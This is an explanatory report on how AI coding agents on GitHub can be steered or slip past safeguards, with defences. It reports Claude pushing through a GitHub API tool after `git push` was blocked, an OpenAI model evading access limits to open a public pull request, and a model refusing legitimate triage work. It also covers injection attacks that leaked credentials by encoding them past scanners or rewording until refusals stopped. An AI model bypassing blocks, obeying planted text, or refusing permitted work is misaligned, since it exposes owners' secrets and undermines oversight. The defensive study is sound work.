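On 31 March 2026, GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that Copilot could work on a branch without opening a pull request. Ben can use this to review a rough attempt in private, but his colleagues won't have a pull request to alert them to it. It also becomes more important to know which workflows start on a push. According to GitHub's settings page, workflows wait when Copilot "pushes changes to a pull request", but the announcement doesn't mention workflows on a branch without one. Ana should test whether workflows wait there too before relying on it in Billing.

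Anthropic's earlier limit was close to GitHub's. In a June 2026 copy of its security page, Anthropic described pushes as "restricted to the current working branch". By November, Anthropic had dropped that restriction, and it gives no reason. Auto-fix may partly explain the change, because it lets a session push to the branch of any pull request that Ben gives it.

The change moved responsibility from Anthropic to its customers. By November, a firm could no longer rely on the June page as a reason to leave main unprotected. A free GitHub plan can't protect Billing, so GitHub wouldn't stop an agent with Ben's credential from pushing to main. A firm on that plan would have to pay for one with branch rules or keep the agent out of Billing.

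The November arrangement does help firms with good branch rules, because GitHub enforces the same rules on pushes from Ben's laptop, a cloud session and any other provider's agent. Ana therefore has one set of rules to maintain and test.

### Git and the API

A program can change a branch on GitHub without running Git, because GitHub's API also accepts requests to create commits, move or delete branches, create tags and merge pull requests. An agent often has tools for both Git and the API.

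In late June 2026, a Classmethod author tested cloud sessions on a project whose settings file prohibited Claude Code from running `git push`. Claude reported that the command was blocked, then that it had pushed the changes with `push_files`, a GitHub tool that uses the API. The author had never set up that tool, which appears to be one of the GitHub tools that Anthropic builds into cloud sessions.

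This is one user's test of a product that was then a preview, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since. The author doesn't report trying to write to any branch other than the session's own, so the test doesn't show whether the working-branch limit applied to the API route. Ben banned one command but may have meant to ban the result, and that general problem doesn't depend on the details of this test.

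A pre-push hook, a script that Git runs before a push, has the same gap. Firms use these hooks to check for mistakes such as a password in the code, but the API doesn't use Git on the session's machine, so it never runs them. A fresh clone also leaves out hooks in Git's own folder, so Ben's cloud sessions may lack a check that works on his laptop.

Classmethod suggests a Claude Code hook, which can run a check before the agent uses a named tool, including the GitHub ones. This closes the gap for the listed tools, but Ana would have to update the list whenever Anthropic adds a tool, and a script could still call the API another way. Branch rules are more dependable because GitHub applies them whichever route a commit takes, including the API.

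Anthropic describes its bans on tags and deletions as limits on pushes, and doesn't say whether the proxy also rejects an API request to delete a branch or publish a release with a new tag. The Write role permits both. In case the proxy allows these requests, Ana can set rulesets that let only chosen people create tags and delete branches. The deletion rule should cover only important branches, so that Ben can still delete his own.

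### Comments that start deployments

Comments don't change any code, but they can still do harm because some firms use them to run their systems. A firm can set up Atlantis or Terraform Cloud, which manage servers and networks from files in a repository, to act on comments in a pull request. It can also write its own workflow that starts on a comment.

Anthropic names both products in its warning about auto-fix replies. Such a tool may mistake these replies for commands from Ben because they come from his account.

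Suppose the firm keeps its server settings in Billing and uses a tool that applies them when a developer comments "deploy". A reviewer asks on Ben's pull request whether the new settings will take effect by themselves. The agent's reply, posted from Ben's account, includes the command. The tool confirms that the account has write access and changes the live servers. The label showing that an agent wrote the reply makes no difference unless the tool checks for it. Branch rules may not help either, because some of these tools deploy from a pull request before anyone merges it.

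When a comment rather than a push starts a workflow, GitHub uses the version of the workflow file on the default branch, usually main, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. An agent therefore can't change what a comment does by editing the workflow on its own branch. But if the workflow downloads the pull request's code and runs it, the agent's code runs with access to whatever secrets the workflow has.

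These workflows can also start when somebody edits or deletes a comment, unless their author limits them to new comments. The Write role includes editing other people's comments, so an agent could in principle turn one of Ana's old comments into a command. A workflow that checks who wrote the comment, rather than who edited it, might then accept the command as hers.

Anthropic suggests turning auto-fix off in such a repository. Ana could instead require deployment commands to come from an account that no agent uses. This is harder than it sounds, because a tool that checks only the account name can't tell whether Ben or an agent replying as Ben wrote the command.

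### Publishing by mistake

An agent can also cause harm by writing somewhere it was not supposed to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got round the restrictions on its outside access, and opened a public pull request.

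OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several participants had already seen it and used the method in their own submissions. One of those submissions came from another company's model, which another firm was testing on the same benchmark. OpenAI later paused access to its model and restored limited use after adding new tests and monitoring.

The benchmark's request was ordinary, not a planted malicious instruction. Many projects tell contributors how to submit work in much the same way. The model had two sets of instructions and followed the less important one. According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up when they met the same restrictions, so firms shouldn't assume that barriers which stopped earlier agents will stop more persistent ones.

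Branch rules couldn't have prevented this, because anyone can propose a change to a public repository from a fork. The harm was the disclosure. Ana's firm faces a similar risk with Shop, where pushing a branch makes its contents public before anyone reviews or merges it. If a session has both Shop and Billing attached, the agent might copy part of Billing's pricing code into a Shop branch to make a test pass.

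Deleting a branch doesn't remove copies that other people have already made, and some rejected updates still leave their contents on GitHub. Enterprise customers can set rules on the format of commit messages and authors' email addresses. According to GitHub, when a commit breaks one of these rules, the branch doesn't change, but the commit still enters the repository, where people can retrieve it. If that commit contained a password, the firm would have to replace the password even though the rule had blocked the update to the branch.

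## Instructions planted in issues, pull requests and files

In prompt injection, an attacker leaves a request where an agent will read it. Chloe's extra sentence in an issue on Shop is about the simplest example. The request can be worded much like the benchmark that led OpenAI's model to publish its work, though that benchmark was not a trap.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, trace the weakness to how language models receive text. The developer's instructions and the material to work on arrive in a single stream, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In older software, a programmer can mark a customer's name as data, and the database will then never run it as a command. Developers have tried marking untrusted text for language models too, but a model may still follow instructions in it.

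### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

How much an attacker gains depends on what else the agent can reach. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. An attacker's text can make such an agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker.

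If Ben attaches both Billing and Shop to one session, the same agent can read Chloe's text and Billing's private code. A session on either repository alone doesn't combine the two, because only staff write in Billing, and Shop, where customers post issues, contains only public code. The agent nearly always has a way to leak the private code too, because agents on GitHub can usually post comments or push branches, and anybody can read those in a public repository.

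Removing one of the three prevents theft but not sabotage. An agent with only Shop attached has little to leak apart from its credentials, but Chloe could still get it to weaken the checkout code.

Many projects run agents in workflows. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's. Not all of these accept text from outsiders, so fewer are at risk.

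### Keys that the agent's commands could still reach

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack he calls "Comment and Control". The name plays on "command and control", the usual term for the servers attackers use to direct hijacked computers. Guan's attack needs no such server, because the attacker both sends the instructions and receives the stolen credentials through GitHub.

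The attack worked against three agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. All three ran on machines that also held credentials.

| Agent | Where the researchers put the instructions | How the credentials came back | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|
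| Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws | The title of a pull request | In a comment, presented as a security finding | Anthropic rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10), blocked one command and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | In a public comment on the issue | Google added warnings to the model's standing instructions and paid $1,337 |
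| GitHub's Copilot agent | A hidden comment in an issue | In an ordinary Git push | GitHub called it a known limitation of the architecture and paid $500 |

The Claude and Gemini agents started by themselves when the text arrived, while somebody had to assign the issue to Copilot.

Guan got past all three of GitHub's protections for Copilot. GitHub's software removed sensitive variables from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, but a command could still read them from the program that launched it. A scanner checked the agent's output for secrets, but the agent had encoded them first. A firewall restricted network access but allowed Git pushes, and one of these pushes carried the credentials out. Techzine reports four stolen credentials, including a GitHub token.

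Hiding a key from a command's own environment is therefore much weaker than keeping the key off the machine, as a Git proxy does.

Guan doubts the fixes went far enough. He told SecurityWeek that Google added warnings but left the agent with the same tools, and that Anthropic blocked a single command instead of granting only the tools a security review needs. He thinks the attack on Claude would work again with different wording, though he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. Techzine reports that GitHub had published plans in March for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall on outgoing traffic.

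Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, did not publish an advisory or assign a CVE, the public identifier that security tools use to look up a flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Many projects tie their workflows to a particular version of an action as a precaution, and without an advisory they could unknowingly stay on a vulnerable version.

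This was a demonstration, and neither SecurityWeek nor Techzine reports that anyone else used the method. GitHub's June documentation says Copilot doesn't receive HTML comments, the kind of hidden text Guan used. Either GitHub began filtering out these comments after his test, or the filter missed his.

### A public comment with private contents

The Copilot attack needed commands and encoding, but an agent that can only read files and write comments can also leak data. Levi, of Noma Security, showed this in *GitLost* (July 2026) by testing GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams describe an automated job in ordinary prose. GitHub's software converts the description into a workflow, and an agent based on Claude or Copilot carries it out.

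Levi's workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

He then opened an issue in a public repository, written as a plausible request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, and the workflow started. The agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment.

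GitHub had safeguards against this. Levi tried variations until a small change in wording got the agent to answer instead of refusing. An attacker could do the same, since opening issues is free.

GitLost is also a demonstration, done on repositories that Noma controlled. An attacker would not need an account at the target firm, but the attack would work only if the firm had a workflow with the same broad read access. Ana could create one with good intentions. If she set up an agent to answer customers' technical questions on Shop, she might let it read every repository so that it could give better answers. Chloe could then ask the agent about Billing.

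Isbarov and colleagues got a similar result with a workflow from Cline, another maker of coding agents. The workflow let anyone start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. A planted issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request got the agent to publicly list its owner's private repositories. This worked in all five runs with GPT-4o mini, an older small model. The same kind of request failed against the Claude and Gemini workflows.

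### What one run leaves for the next

An attack on one run of a workflow can affect another, though developers often treat runs as separate. In August 2026 researchers at Novee Security showed this in a workflow that OpenAI's Codex used to find duplicate issues. An attacker could plant instructions that made one agent create a file, which then influenced a second agent. The second agent might follow the attacker's instructions without ever seeing the attacker's issue.

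SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports three more results from Novee. Hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code on the workflow's machine, which might expose access tokens and let the attacker change the repository. A later flaw let data out inside requests to an attacker-controlled repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In Google's Gemini CLI, the researchers used a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 to read credentials from the program that had launched the agent's commands.

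Guan had found the same weakness in Copilot, and Isbarov and colleagues found it in Gemini. In all, three groups of researchers recovered keys from the parent program after a vendor had kept those keys out of the commands' environment.

These were also demonstrations. The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations. Projects write or copy their own workflow files, so a fix to the vendor's product may not update those files. Novee advises firms to review their workflows and limit what the tokens can do.

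### A case that reached a software release

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Cline went through something close to a real attack. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the company's account.

On 21 December, Cline added a workflow in which Claude read every new issue on its public repository. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run commands. The workflow's token could read code and write to issues but not push code, so a stranger who took control of Claude couldn't change Cline's source code directly.

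The stranger could still reach the release process through GitHub's cache, which stores files so that workflows don't have to download or build them each time. Workflows on the same branch can share the cache. Someone running commands in the issue workflow could force out the legitimate files and put altered ones in their place. Cline's nightly release workflow, which had the credentials for publishing Cline's software, would then load the altered files.

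| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately |
| 9 February | Khan published it after getting no response, and Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes |
| 9 February | While replacing its keys, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active |
| 17 February | Somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |
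| 17 February, about eight hours later | Cline had published a clean version and revoked the token |

The unauthorised version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an instruction to install another program, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline found nothing malicious in the release, but the same token would have let the publisher distribute malware. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces a public advisory that confirms the unauthorised release.

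How the publisher got the token is less clear. Rizwan presents the issue workflow as the source of the exposure and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. But he doesn't trace the theft step by step, so the attack probably began with the planted issue, though this isn't proven.

Rizwan writes that giving a model command access while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline removed the workflows, stopped using the cache wherever publishing keys are present, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to each release. Its staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, so Cline now tests whether the old credential itself still works.

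### Settings files from a stranger's branch

Coding agents look for a file of project conventions, such as which test command to use. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Gemini reads `GEMINI.md`. The agent gives this file more weight than the text of a pull request because the project's own developers normally write it. But when an agent reviews an outsider's pull request, the workflow may download the outsider's version of the project, including this file.

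Isbarov and colleagues tested this and other attacks in work first released in June 2026. Their tool, GitInject, creates a temporary repository, installs a provider's real workflow and plants the hostile text. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any customer. Afterwards, the tool checks what happened and deletes the repository.

Simulators that researchers use to test agents can miss attacks that work in live runs. Of 14 such attacks, AgentDojo missed 10 and two other simulators missed all 14. A simulated machine lacks what earlier steps leave on a real one, such as a GitHub token that the standard download step saves to disk.

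The team tried eleven attacks on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so there were 23 combinations. Fifteen of them succeeded with at least one of the models tested.

| What the attacker wanted | Successful combinations | Attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 | 10 |
| Get a reviewing agent to overlook a flaw | 5 | 6 |
| List private repositories | 1 | 3 |
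| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

The last kind of attack uses a very long pull request to make the agent do expensive work. In one test, each attack cost the repository's owner $1.11 and the attacker nothing.

To mislead a reviewer, the researchers submitted a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a settings file in which they told the agent that another team reviews such code. Claude left the flaw out of its review but reported it when the researchers removed the file.

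Six of the nine models tested refused every instruction planted in the body of a pull request or issue, but seven of the nine followed instructions planted in a settings file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both settings-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed the planted instructions in both. Better models may resist these attacks, but a firm can't count on it.

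Each combination ran five times per model, and all five runs always gave the same result. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 43%, so a failed attack in this study doesn't prove that a workflow is safe. Two of the settings-file attacks also worked on the code host GitLab and on Hugging Face.

Ben could have the same problem in a cloud session, which starts from a fresh clone and loads the clone's `CLAUDE.md`. If he asks Claude to finish a contributor's branch, he should first check whether the contributor changed that file.

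### How often people plant such text

The demonstrations show what is possible but not how common it is. Nakibly, of the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel, and Babo, also of Radware, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments. They collected every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, and used an archive for comments and for earlier months. The archive holds only a small sample of recent activity, so their figures for comments are too low.

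They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but most agents receive. About 4.9 million items had hidden text, most of it harmless notes and markers from other software. Two models narrowed these to 13,141 items. In 60% of those, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281 with text addressed to an AI agent.

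| Purpose of the hidden text | Number | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | Almost entirely the project's owners, members and bots |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | Mostly contributors and project members, partly through templates |
| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 | Mostly contributors and project members, largely through templates |
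| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | 29 outsiders, 13 repository owners and one account since deleted |

About 2% of the findings were hostile, or one item in 3.3 million. The study counted only hidden text, so these figures leave out attacks in plain view, such as Chloe's sentence, and the true number of planted instructions is higher.

The 43 attacks were targeted. Nineteen were aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. In 24, the attacker addressed the text to a particular agent that the project ran, usually the one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the workflow. The most common aim was to steal secrets.

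Other attackers wanted smaller things. Eleven of the attacks were the same issue, which one account posted in its own repositories to get visiting agents to follow it and star its projects. Another attack targeted a small game whose owner has an agent build features players request. A request for a new command also asked the agent to give the player a million points and keep that secret during review. A customer could try the same on Shop with a discount code.

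Some of the attackers may have been researchers hunting for flaws. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove a test worked, and the typical attacker's account was nearly three years old. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because such a service can receive real secrets.

The researchers replayed all 43 attacks against five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with imitation tools that recorded what each model tried to do. They didn't measure whether any of the original attacks had succeeded. Four models never carried out a planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight in whole or in part, mostly while acting as an agent that sorts issues. Firms tend to choose small models for that work because the agent runs on every new issue.

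When a model refuses, the legitimate work also goes undone. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items. Someone might be able to keep an issue from being sorted just by adding text that looks hostile. The replay covered only one response per attack and used simplified prompts, so it gives a rough idea of the danger, not a success rate.

As of 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the planted text itself. An agent can still read the text of a closed issue, so Ana should delete a hostile issue or edit the text out.

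Legitimate uses of hidden notes are growing faster than attacks. The rate at which projects left such notes for their own agents rose fivefold between June and September. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in ten projects that record that an agent has approved a change or skipped a check. Anyone who can comment can type an identical note. The researchers haven't yet seen an attacker copy a real one, and they didn't check whether the projects' software verifies who wrote the note.

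### Removing hidden text

A filter can delete HTML comments before the agent reads an issue. In the replay, this stopped all eight attacks that had previously succeeded. The filter has little downside, and an agent that sorts customers' issues rarely needs hidden text.

The filter does not remove visible text. Guan's instructions to Claude were in a title, and Levi's request was the visible body of the issue. The filter also removes notes that projects write for their own agents and any notices asking visiting agents to behave in a certain way.

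Using a model to look for hostile meaning instead seems hard to do well. One of the models in Nakibly and Babo's search labelled 1,019 items as attacks, after the template check, and only 32 were. Such a filter would mostly block innocent text. Matching suspicious phrases did no better, because GitHub is full of people discussing prompt injection.

### Checking who wrote the text

Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, with software that strips hidden text written by outsiders and keeps what the project's members and bots write. A stricter version starts the agent only for trusted authors. Isbarov and colleagues tested that version and several other defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks.

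| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Review tasks that still worked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not saving the GitHub token to disk | 6 | 5 |
| Taking away command tools | 5 | 4 |
| Deleting Markdown files, including settings files, before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 |
| Starting the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
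| Token, tool, Markdown and author measures together | 0 | 3 |

One line in the workflow file, `persist-credentials: false`, prevents the token from being saved, and it had no drawbacks in these tests. Every project with such a workflow should add it.

The author check stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It doesn't stop attacks from a colleague's hijacked account or from a hostile settings file that somebody has already merged. It also blocks the people an agent on Shop is meant to help.

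The check also has to cover the person who wrote the text, because Ben may assign Chloe's issue to the agent himself.

Letting the agent advise but not merge stopped none of the attacks, because the harm came from the misleading review or the leaked credential. This restriction does keep a fooled agent from merging the change.

### Limiting the network

A network allowlist lists the internet addresses a session may contact. According to Anthropic, a new environment for Claude's cloud sessions starts on the "Limited" setting, which by default permits package registries and some other common sites. Ben can add addresses, or clear a checkbox to leave out the default list. Changes reach running sessions within about a minute, so he can restrict a session if he notices unusual activity. Administrators can't impose one list on everyone's personal environments, but an Owner can share a standard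 environment.

The list would stop an agent from sending Billing's code to an attacker's server. Several of the 43 attacks on GitHub tried to send data to outside addresses.

The allowlist wouldn't have stopped Comment and Control. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, GitHub traffic goes through the Git proxy instead of the allowlist, whatever network level Ben picks, so the allowlist can't keep Billing's code out of a public branch on Shop. Connector traffic also bypasses it by going through Anthropic's servers, so Ben should turn off the connectors a task doesn't need.

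Attackers can also send stolen data out through an allowed site if it accepts uploads from anyone, as in Novee's route through Hugging Face. Allowing a whole domain lets the agent reach the attacker's page as well as the useful ones.

### Separating reading from writing

A workflow can also give the agent no write access. The agent reads the issue and produces a request, such as "add the label 'checkout'". A separate step with no model holds the write token and carries out only the kinds of request that the workflow's author declared in advance. If Chloe tells the agent to push a change, the second step has no way to do it.

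How well this separation works depends on what the declared write can contain. An agent that can only choose a label from a fixed list of ten can hardly leak a secret, but one that can post a comment can leak a whole file. In GitLost, the agent's only write was a comment that its workflow allowed, and that comment contained the leaked data. The separation also doesn't limit what the agent reads.

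A narrow output can still be dangerous if something else relies on it. In eight of the attacks Nakibly and Babo found, the planted text tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by getting a sorting agent to report that an issue had already passed its checks. They advise never letting a model's verdict open a security gate by itself.

### Which defence would have stopped each case

The entries below are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun these attacks against every defence. "Ignoring outsiders' text" means checking who wrote the text as well as who started the agent.

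| Case | Removing hidden text | Ignoring outsiders' text | Network allowlist | Read-only agent with a separate writing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, Claude | No, it was in a title | Yes | No | Only for the GitHub token, since a permitted comment could carry the other key |
| Comment and Control, Gemini | No, it was in visible text | Yes | No | No, a permitted comment could carry the key |
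| Comment and Control, Copilot | Yes | Yes | No, the data left in a Git push | No, because the agent's job is to push code |
| GitLost | No, it was in visible text | Yes | No | No, the comment was a permitted write |
| Novee, Claude Code | Yes | Yes | For the later flaw, if it blocked Hugging Face | Only for changes to the repository |
| Novee, Gemini | Only if the text was hidden | Yes | Only if the credentials left through another site | Only for the GitHub token |
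| Novee, Codex | Only if the text was hidden | Yes | No | Only if the second agent started on a clean machine |
| Cline's issue workflow | No, a title was enough | Yes | Probably not, because the cache is GitHub's own | No, the agent already couldn't push code |

Ignoring outsiders' text works in every row, but on Shop it would stop the agent from doing its main job. Where the agent has to read customers' issues, Ana would do better to limit what it can reach. Giving the agent read access only to Shop would have prevented a leak like GitLost, and keeping every key off its machine would have defeated Comment and Control. To avoid Cline's mistake, she would also have to keep the workflow that publishes or deploys the software from loading a cache that the issue workflow can change.

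## Approval before a command, a workflow run or a merge

None of the defences against planted text stops every attack, so firms also rely on a person to review and approve the agent's work. Suppose Ben's agent is fixing the rounding error in Billing. Someone could approve the work before the agent runs a command, before GitHub runs the firm's workflows on the new code, or before the code is merged into main.

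| Approval point | What the approver sees | What could already have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | One command, or a written plan | Very little, though the agent may already have read hostile text |
| Before workflows run | The changes on the agent's branch | The agent has run its own commands and pushed the code, which anyone can read if the repository is public |
| Before the merge | The changes, the test results and other reviewers' comments | Workflows have run the code, perhaps with the firm's secrets |

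Few firms require approval before all three of commands, workflow runs and merges. In a Claude cloud session, only Plan mode asks the user for approval before the agent starts editing. GitHub starts the workflows as soon as the agent pushes, and merging into main requires approval only if an administrator has created a branch rule for it.

### The modes of a cloud session

In November 2026, Anthropic offered the Plan, Accept edits and Auto modes in cloud sessions, but not Manual, which would let Ben see each command before it runs.

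In Plan mode, Claude can run commands while it prepares its plan, and a classifier normally reviews them. Once Ben approves the plan, the session switches to a mode that allows editing. In the terminal he can choose to approve each edit from then on, but he can't in a cloud session, so the plan approval is presumably his last chance to object before the agent pushes.

Accept edits mode lets Claude push a branch without stopping, but it is stricter in the terminal. There, Claude can edit files and run a few file commands, such as moving or deleting files, without asking, but it still asks before running most other commands.

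In Auto mode, the classifier decides. In all three modes, the agent pushes its branch before Ben reviews the changes. He can then comment on individual lines, send the agent back to work or open a pull request.

### What the classifier lets through

According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or firm has written. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

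| What Ben's agent tries to do in Auto mode | Default decision |
|---|---|
| Push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including main | Allow, after checking the content of the push |
| Force push | Block |
| Merge a pull request that no human has approved, approve its own, or disable tests | Block |
| Post a comment that is a command to a deployment tool | Block |
| Copy code from a private repository to a public one | Block |
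| Change a workflow so that a secret goes to a new destination | Block |

Some of these rules address dangers described earlier. The classifier should stop Ben's agent from sending a reviewer a reply that would start a deployment, and from copying Billing's pricing code into Shop.

The first row is the weak point for Billing, where a push to main deploys the code. Another default rule blocks production deployments, but Anthropic doesn't explain which rule applies to such a push. The edited deployment workflow from the earlier example might also pass, because the key would still go to the same server.

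When Claude Code itself sends an action to the classifier, it includes Ben's messages, the agent's commands and the project's `CLAUDE.md`. It leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach the classifier directly. In cloud sessions on Anthropic's infrastructure, Anthropic's servers do the review instead, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they leave out the same material. If the servers also use `CLAUDE.md`, an attacker who changed that file on a contributor's branch could influence both the agent and the model checking it.

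If Ben sets a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I've looked", the classifier blocks pushes until he lifts it. In a long session, though, Claude Code shortens old conversation to save space and may drop that message, and the limit with it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee, or an ask rule if Ben only wants to approve each push. Both match the command as written, so a rule about `git push` doesn't catch a push through GitHub's API, which Classmethod found Claude using instead.

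To allow a force push, Ben has to name both the action and the branch, so a quick "go ahead" from his phone shouldn't be enough. After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, so a cloud session running overnight would presumably wait for Ben.

Anthropic warns that Auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

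### Whether people catch dangerous commands

Anthropic's main argument for Auto mode is that people stop reading approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, and an Anthropic engineering post put the rate at 93%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself.

An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Only 143 refused the command, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

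| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In about one case in ten, both the tester and the classifier let the command through.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than Ben would be with Billing. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product. But the gap is large, and Ben seems very unlikely to refuse 89% of such commands while on a train, after approving dozens of harmless ones.

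Anthropic also found that among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in Auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from people who choose Auto mode.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off, so the test shows much more about how well the models resist planted text than about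 what the classifier adds.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests, since they reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down over design, but the rejections still show that people read plans. For a task that Ben starts from his phone, Plan mode looks like a better use of his attention than dozens of permission prompts.

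### Whether an isolated machine makes approval unnecessary

The other argument for dropping Manual mode is that a cloud session's machine holds little worth protecting. The GitHub token stays outside it, and network access is limited by default. If Claude deletes the wrong folder, Ben loses some time and can start a new session. Prompting him before every command would add very little protection and would stop the session whenever he put his phone away.

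This argument works for commands that affect only the machine, but not for a push, a comment or a request to GitHub's API, which all change something outside it. A typical task includes few such actions, so asking Ben to approve only those wouldn't cause much fatigue. Anthropic has no cloud mode that asks only about these actions. Ask rules come closest, but Ben would have to think of every way the agent might take such an action.

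Anthropic also recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Ben can't review actions one by one in a cloud session, so if he needs to change how Billing deploys, he should work in the terminal or through Remote Control, with Manual mode on. Ordinary fixes to Billing can still go to a cloud session if Ana has a branch rule that stops the session from pushing to main.

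### Before workflows run on the agent's code

When GitHub's Copilot cloud agent pushes changes to a pull request, the repository's workflows don't start until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

GitHub tells the approver to inspect the proposed changes before approving a workflow run, and to be especially alert to changes to the workflow files in `.github/workflows/`. The approver should also read any script that those workflows run, since changing the script can do just as much damage. When Ben approves the run, he lets the agent's code run with whatever secrets and permissions the workflows have, though he may think he is only checking whether the tests pass.

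Anyone with write access can click the button to run the workflows, and GitHub doesn't describe any exception for the person who gave Copilot the task. Ben could therefore assign Chloe's issue to Copilot, glance at the result and run the workflows himself. If Chloe's text led the agent to add code that copies secrets, they could be stolen before Ana saw the pull request.

On 13 March 2026, GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that repository administrators can turn off "Require approval for workflow runs", which is on by default. Workflows then start as soon as Copilot pushes. GitHub explained that waiting for a person to approve the workflows slows down the checks on Copilot's work.

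GitHub warns that removing this approval step could let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Ana can choose differently for each repository. If Shop's workflows only run tests, with a read-only token and no secrets, letting them start automatically adds little risk. In Billing she should keep requiring approval, at least while any workflow on a branch can access the deployment key.

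She doesn't get this step with a Claude cloud session, because the agent pushes with Ben's credential and GitHub starts the workflows as it would for Ben's own push. Storing the deployment key in an environment that only the main branch can use protects it in both cases, and doesn't depend on anyone reading the changes.

### Two people for one change

Ana can set a branch rule that requires a number of approvals before GitHub allows a merge into main. GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests they opened, so a change with one required approval normally needs both an author and a reviewer. This protects the firm against mistakes and dishonest employees, and a thief who takes over Ben's account also needs a second person to agree.

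An agent with its own account can undermine the rule that someone other than the author must approve a pull request. Suppose Ben asks Copilot to change Billing. Copilot opens the pull request, so GitHub lists Copilot as the author. If Ben's approval counted, he could satisfy the rule without anyone else reviewing the change he asked for.

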